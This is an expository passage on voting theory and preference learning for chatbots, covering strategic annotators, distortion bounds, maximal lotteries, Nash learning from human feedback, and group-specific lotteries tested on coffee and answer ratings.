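Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences because the fitted rewards follow the Borda count. A false answer to one kind of comparison can be enough, so annotators don't have to submit a false ranking.

Suppose x, y and c each make up a third of the sample, so that x gets a higher reward than y. The 55% who prefer y can reduce x's score by choosing c whenever they see it next to x. If a share m of all annotators does this, x's lead over y falls from 0.5s − 0.05 to

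0.5s − 0.05 − s·m

When s is one third, y overtakes x once more than 35% of annotators misreport. If c makes up 12% of the sample, y overtakes x once just over 8% misreport. Supporters of x can't counter this by exaggerating, because they already rank x first and y last.

Whether annotators would do this depends on what they know and what they want. Someone paid to compare responses may not care how the chatbot turns out, and one person's answers have little effect on a large dataset. Customers who rate a chatbot they use have more at stake, and an organised group could have a noticeable effect. Annotators don't usually see each other's answers, so they would have to guess which response is the main rival to their favourite. But the neural networks that Holliday and colleagues trained needed little information to manipulate the Borda count.

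Stanford lists strategic answers, fatigue and changes of context among the reasons why annotations may not reveal what people prefer. It suggests, among other remedies, giving more weight to annotators whose answers are consistent. That would reduce the influence of careless annotators, but not of strategic annotators who choose c over x every time.

Majority-vote labels would prevent this particular manipulation, because y already wins under Copeland's rule and its supporters have nothing to gain. Such labels can't prevent all manipulation, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to Copeland's rule, however it breaks ties. People who can submit responses as well as judge them could also add paraphrases of c until x moves ahead of y. Procaccia and colleagues' weights would protect against added paraphrases, but not against false answers.

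## What is lost in welfare, and objectives without a single ranking

A rule that counts the places between two alternatives is vulnerable to clones and false reports. Whether to accept this depends on how much better off people are when the rule uses the extra information. *Distortion* measures this as the best achievable total utility divided by the total utility of what the rule picks. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people get half the total utility they could have had.

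In Maskin's scenario 3, 45% of voters rank the options x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. The Borda count puts x first, while majority rule puts y first. If everyone values their first, second and third choices at 10, 6 and 0, x has a total utility of 780 per 100 voters and y has 550, so choosing y has a distortion of 780/550, or 1.42. If the values are 10, 1 and 0, x has 505 and y has 550, so choosing x has a distortion of 1.09. To measure how much welfare is lost by requiring independence, we therefore have to assume which utilities are likely or look for the worst case. Either way, we have to add up different people's utilities, which Arrow refused to do.

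### The average cost of independence

Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, tested rules on one pair of alternatives at a time. Each rule takes everyone's full rankings as input and picks one of the two. Its *pairwise distortion* is the higher of the two alternatives' total utilities divided by the total for the one it picked. They compared majority rule, which satisfies independence, with the Borda count, Copeland's rule, plurality rule and *half-approval*, which gives a point to every alternative in the top half of a person's ranking.

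They used 30 voters and up to 15 alternatives, and averaged over 10,000 random profiles. The utilities came from three sources:

- random numbers between 0 and 1;
- random positions on a plane, where an alternative costs a voter more the further away it is;
- ratings from 1 to 5 in a dataset of 95 people and 16 bars.

In all three cases, the Borda count and Copeland's rule did better than majority rule, and their lead grew as the number of alternatives increased. Plurality rule did worse than majority rule, and it got worse with more alternatives. Half-approval did about as well as majority rule. So whether information about other alternatives helps depends on how well the rule uses it.

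However, the average loss from requiring independence is at most a few per cent, since the scale for the averages runs only from 1 to 1.03. For the worst pair in each profile, where the scale runs to 1.3, the Borda count and Copeland's rule have a larger advantage.

These tests probably favor the Borda count and understate the welfare lost by requiring independence. If utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, a person's first, second and third choices among three have average utilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The steps are equal, as the Borda count assumes. The bar ratings are a fairer test because they need not be equally spaced. On the other hand, when each voter's utilities are drawn independently, the totals for x and y move closer together as the electorate grows, so choosing the wrong one matters less. In a real population, a large group may care strongly about the same thing, and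 the resulting difference in totals doesn't disappear in a bigger electorate. Delemazure and colleagues leave correlated votes for future work.

Copeland's success also shows that strength of preference is only part of the explanation. The rule uses only majority contest results and ignores how far apart anyone ranks x and y. But x's results against 13 other alternatives are evidence of how much people like x in general, and majority rule discards that evidence too.

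### The worst case on a line

The result changes if someone can choose the other alternatives. Suppose voters and alternatives are points on a line, and each voter wants the chosen alternative to be as near as possible. Distortion is now the voters' total distance to the chosen alternative divided by their total distance to the better one.

The distortion of majority rule is at most 3. It reaches 3 when x is at 0, y is at 1, half of the voters are at y, and the other half are at the midpoint and rank x first. The vote is tied, and we break the tie in favour of x. For every two voters, the total distance is 1.5 to x and 0.5 to y, which gives the ratio of 3. Adding other alternatives makes no difference, because majority rule ignores them when it compares x and y.

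Evenly spaced alternatives between x and y would reveal that half the voters barely prefer x. The table shows the worst case over all voter positions, first when a helpful designer positions the other alternatives and then when an adversary does. There are m alternatives in total, including x and y.

| Rule | Helpful designer | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, Copeland's rule | 3 | 3 |
| Borda count | (m + 1)/(m − 1) | 2m − 1 |
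| Odd Borda | (2m − 1)/(2m − 3) | 4m − 5 |
| One point for each of a person's top k | 2 | No limit |
| Plurality rule | 3 | No limit |

The fourth row's value of 2 holds only when k is between 2 and m − 2. *Odd Borda* gives 0 points for last place and 1, 3, 5 and so on for the places above it. With five alternatives, the Borda count's worst case is 1.5 with a helpful designer and 9 with an adversary.

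Suppose there are five alternatives, and the adversary places three near-copies of x just to its right. Four voters who live just beyond the copies rank x fourth and y last. A fifth voter, slightly past the midpoint between x and y, ranks y first and x last. Each of the four gives x a lead of one point over y, and the fifth gives y a lead of four, so x and y tie. If y wins the tie, the total distance is about 4.5, compared with 0.5 for x. Delemazure and colleagues conclude that independence is the better choice when an adversary selects the alternatives. They also consider evenly spaced alternatives more natural than bunched ones. That is reasonable for sites along a road, but less so for a chatbot's responses, which tend to come in clusters of paraphrases.

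### Why win rates do not reveal total utility

Developers who train reward models often lack full rankings from each annotator, because each annotator may compare only one pair of responses. They then know how often each response wins, but not which choices would have come from the same person.

Suppose each annotator values every response between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley-Terry model:

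Probability of picking x over y = σ(η(u(x) − u(y)))

η measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. When η is close to 0, they choose almost at random. When η is 4.6, a person picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time, and this error rate falls toward 0 as η grows.

Mistakes are useful here because people make more of them when they care less, so win rates contain some information about strength of preference. If the probability rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the win rate would reveal the difference between two responses' average utilities exactly. But Halpern and colleagues note that with any other curve, two populations can have the same win rates and different totals. Here is an example with η = 4.6:

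| | Population 1: value of a, value of b | Population 2: value of a, value of b |
|---|---|---|
| One person in eight | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Seven people in eight | 0, 0.061 | 0.061, 0 |
| Average utility | 0.125, 0.054 | 0.054, 0.125 |
| How often a beats b | 50% | 50% |

In population 1, the one person who cares a lot picks a 99% of the time and the other seven pick it 43% of the time, which averages 50%. Population 2 is the mirror image, so it has the same win rate. The better response has more than twice the average utility of the other, but we can't tell which response is better from any amount of this kind of data.

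The curve causes this by giving weak preferences too much influence. A difference of 0.061 is about a sixteenth of the full range, but it moves a person's choice from 50% to 57%, a seventh of the way to 99%.

The model also assumes that η is the same for everyone. An annotator who clicks carelessly produces the same data as one who has weak preferences, so a rule that uses mistakes to estimate the strength of preferences will give careless people less influence. Assuming equal noise therefore brings back Arrow's problem of comparing utilities between people.

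### Bounds for any rule and for the Borda winner

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turned this example into a limit on every possible rule. Suppose there are many responses, one of which is like a in population 1 while all the others are like b. Every pair splits evenly, so a rule can only guess which response is the special one, and it will almost always guess wrong. The loss is then a factor of about 2.33. Making the majority's preferences weaker still, and the majority correspondingly larger, brings the factor up to

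D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

If each annotator makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D, however many annotators there are. For large η, D is approximately η/2.

Choosing the Borda winner, the response that a standard reward model ranks first, has a distortion of at most D². For large η, its worst-case distortion is at least about η, which is twice the best possible guarantee. The exact worst case is unknown.

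| How often people pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | η | Best possible guarantee, D | Upper bound for the Borda winner, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

More reliable annotators weaken the guarantee, because their answers reveal less about how much they care. If nobody ever makes a mistake, the Borda winner's distortion has no limit. Suppose three people have different favourites among four responses, and all rank the remaining response, c, second. Then c wins with 6 points out of 18, even if each person values only their own favourite and c is worth nothing to anyone.

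#### When training keeps the model close to its original behaviour

D² applies only if the chatbot can move all the way to the response with the highest reward. In practice, a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour, which can make the loss much larger. Again let η be 4.6:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 95% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
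| How often it beats c | 5.1% | 5.9% | – |

If c makes up 98% of the sampled responses and a and b make up 1% each, comparisons with c determine the rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a. This does no harm if the chatbot can produce c, but if its original version almost never wrote c, the penalty limits it to a and b. It then moves towards b, even though b has a quarter of a's average utility and loses to a 70% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with η. The losses have no limit if developers do not draw the two responses in each comparison independently.

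This also matters for public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous responses, and it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

The exponential loss occurs only when the responses that annotators compare are sampled differently from those that the chatbot originally produced. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) gave a more favourable analysis of a version that caps the rewards before training the chatbot on them. As Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) summarise it in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of η if both responses in every comparison come independently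 from the original chatbot. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses without abandoning reward models, but they have to control how the compared responses are sampled.

### Maximal lotteries

A reward model has to rank responses in a single order, even when majority preferences form a cycle. A *maximal lottery* instead picks an alternative at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it by majority on average. Kreweras introduced the idea, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

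With margins measured as shares of the population, suppose a beats b by 0.1 (55% to 45%), b beats c by 0.2, and c beats a by 0.3. Let A, B and C be the probabilities that the lottery gives to a, b and c. Its average margins are:

- against a: 0.3C − 0.1B
- against b: 0.1A − 0.2C
- against c: 0.2B − 0.3A

None of these may be negative, which is possible only if all three are zero. So B = 3C and A = 2C. Since the probabilities add up to one, the lottery gives 1/3 to a, 1/2 to b and 1/6 to c. Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

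Other rules treat this cycle differently. Split Cycle discards the smallest majority, a over b, and elects b. The Borda count ranks a last and ties b and c, because b and c each have a combined margin of 0.1 over the other two options.

Maximal lotteries keep several of Arrow's conditions. They exist for every profile, and they treat people alike, so nobody is a dictator. They also respect unanimity, in the sense that y gets no probability if everyone prefers x to y. If y had some probability, we could move it to x. The new lottery would do at least as well against every alternative and better against y, so it would beat the original, which is impossible if the original was maximal.

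They give up the social ranking. We can compare any two lotteries by their average margin, and this comparison satisfies independence because the margin between a and b depends only on how people order a and b. But it can cycle, as in the theorem by Brandl and Brandt. Ranking the alternatives by their probabilities violates independence. If the people who rank c above a move c to last place, a beats both of the others and gets all the probability, although nobody has changed their order of a and b.

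Halpern and colleagues note that exact clones do not affect a maximal lottery. If we add a copy of c that people find exactly as good, the two versions share c's 1/6. Approximate clones can affect the lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer a to b, so a gets all the probability. We then add a version of b with one word changed. Suppose 50.1% prefer this new version to a, and people are evenly split between the two versions of b. Any lottery that gives a some probability now loses to the new version, so a gets none. Such a small change matters only when a contest is very close, but it can then take all the probability away from the winner.

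A maximal lottery also represents minorities less than its randomness might suggest. If 51% of people prefer x to every other alternative, x gets all the probability. The lottery mixes alternatives only when no single one is unbeaten, and even then the probabilities do not reflect how many people support each alternative.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to chatbots. Instead of giving each response a reward, it uses a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Training is a game in which two versions of the chatbot answer the same prompt, and each is trained to produce the response that people are more likely to prefer. At equilibrium, neither can gain by changing how it responds. In practice, developers approach the equilibrium by training the chatbot against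 versions of itself, with a penalty on both players for moving away from the original chatbot. Without that penalty, the equilibrium for one prompt with a finite list of responses is the maximal lottery.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, D. The proof is short. As the difference in utility between two responses grows from 0 to 1, the win rate rises most steeply at the start, with a slope of η/4. The average slope over the whole range is ηℓ, where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η. It follows that x's win rate against y can exceed one half by at most

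η · (¼ × average utility of x − ℓ × average utility of y)

The equilibrium wins at least half the time against any policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So a quarter of the equilibrium's average utility is at least ℓ times the best average utility, which means the best average utility is at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times the equilibrium's. The proof for the Borda winner uses the same inequality twice, so its bound is D².

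The guarantee also holds when a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as long as we compare it only with policies that stay at least as close. The guarantee does not depend on how developers sample the comparisons. In the example with a, b and c, Nash learning would compare a with b directly and move towards a.

The Borda count can still do better than Nash learning. With reliable annotators, Nash learning chooses y in Maskin's scenario 3 because a majority prefers y to each of the others, even if x has a much higher total utility. The bounds compare worst cases, but Delemazure and colleagues found that the Borda count did better than majority comparisons on average.

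Nash learning also shares the Borda count's weakness when a system is unsure of the outcomes of its actions. In the example with drinks, everyone prefers a guaranteed coffee to a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of water. Yet the gamble beats the coffee by an average margin of 0.2, because it yields tea, which beats coffee, more often than water, which loses to coffee. Hesitant answers would help here, since many people would waver between tea and coffee but few between coffee and water.

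### One lottery for everyone, or one for each group

A guarantee about average utility across all users does not protect any particular group. Suppose half of the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the reverse. Any single lottery over the two responses gives an average utility of 0.5. If the system can identify each user's type, it can give everyone the response they want and raise the average to 1.

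Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that uses group membership in this way. It learns a lottery for each group and mixes the lotteries for a user who belongs to several groups. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the method's distortion is at most D in every group at once, measured against the best single lottery for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response and the system is allowed to choose it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

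They tested it on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees, and the researchers defined six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In the second, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen characters. The learning methods saw one simulated comparison per person, based on that person's ratings, with ties broken at random. Every lottery had to stay fairly close to a uniform random choice. The researchers measured distortion using the ratings of people outside the training data. The table shows the distortion of the worst-off group, averaged over many runs.

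| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one lottery for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, the worst-off group fared worse under Nash learning than under a random choice. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. With noisier comparisons (η = 4), the group-based method still did better than Nash learning, by 1.09 to 1.27 for the coffees and 1.06 to 1.32 for the answers.

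The results also suggest that the worst-case bounds are very pessimistic. The main comparisons contained no mistakes apart from ties, so D is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee, yet no learning method lost more than a factor of 1.36 on average. But these policies chose among only four coffees or six fixed answers. The experiments did not include training a language model, which has to generalise to new prompts and responses. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data, so other groups might benefit less.

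### Asking for more than one comparison

The limit D depends on asking each annotator only one question. With one answer per person, a population split between strong, opposite preferences looks the same as one in which nobody cares. If we ask each person about the same pair twice and they answer independently each time, people who don't care will repeat their answer half the time. With η = 4.6, people who value one response at 1 and the other at 0 will repeat their answer 98% of the time.

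Asking the same person about different pairs can also help. In the example behind D, someone who picks the special response a over b will also pick a over c 57% of the time. Among the other responses, one choice doesn't help predict the next. A rule that uses the correlation between choices involving a can identify a, even though every win rate is 50%.

A rule may have to choose an unpopular response to benefit from extra comparisons from each annotator. Gölz and colleagues alter the example slightly so that response a loses to every other response by a small majority. In this version, even with two or more comparisons per annotator, D still applies to any rule that gives such a loser no more probability than a uniform random choice would, including the Borda count and maximal lotteries. Developers can therefore use extra questions to learn that a minority cares a great deal, but they still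 have to decide whether that should outweigh a majority.

Asking each annotator for two comparisons also lets developers pursue other objectives, such as equality. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but someone who cares about equality will prefer the first. Halpern and colleagues report that developers cannot tell which response distributes utility more equally from one comparison per annotator, even if utilities are weighted sums of known features. Under mild further conditions, developers can use two comparisons per annotator to learn how the different types of people are distributed, and can then maximise any welfare function.

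They describe two other sources of information. One is asking annotators for the best of three responses instead of the better of two, which in some models identifies people's utilities almost completely. The other is how long annotators take to answer, which can indicate how strong their preferences are. These times cost nothing extra to collect, but an annotator may also be slow because the responses are long or difficult.

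Some values do not show up in comparisons of single decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two goods and two recipients, where annotators choose who should get one good at a time. Someone who wants the goods spread evenly may have no preference about either good on its own, yet care very much that the same person doesn't get both. To reveal this preference, annotators would have to compare whole policies for distributing the goods, not just answer more questions about single goods.
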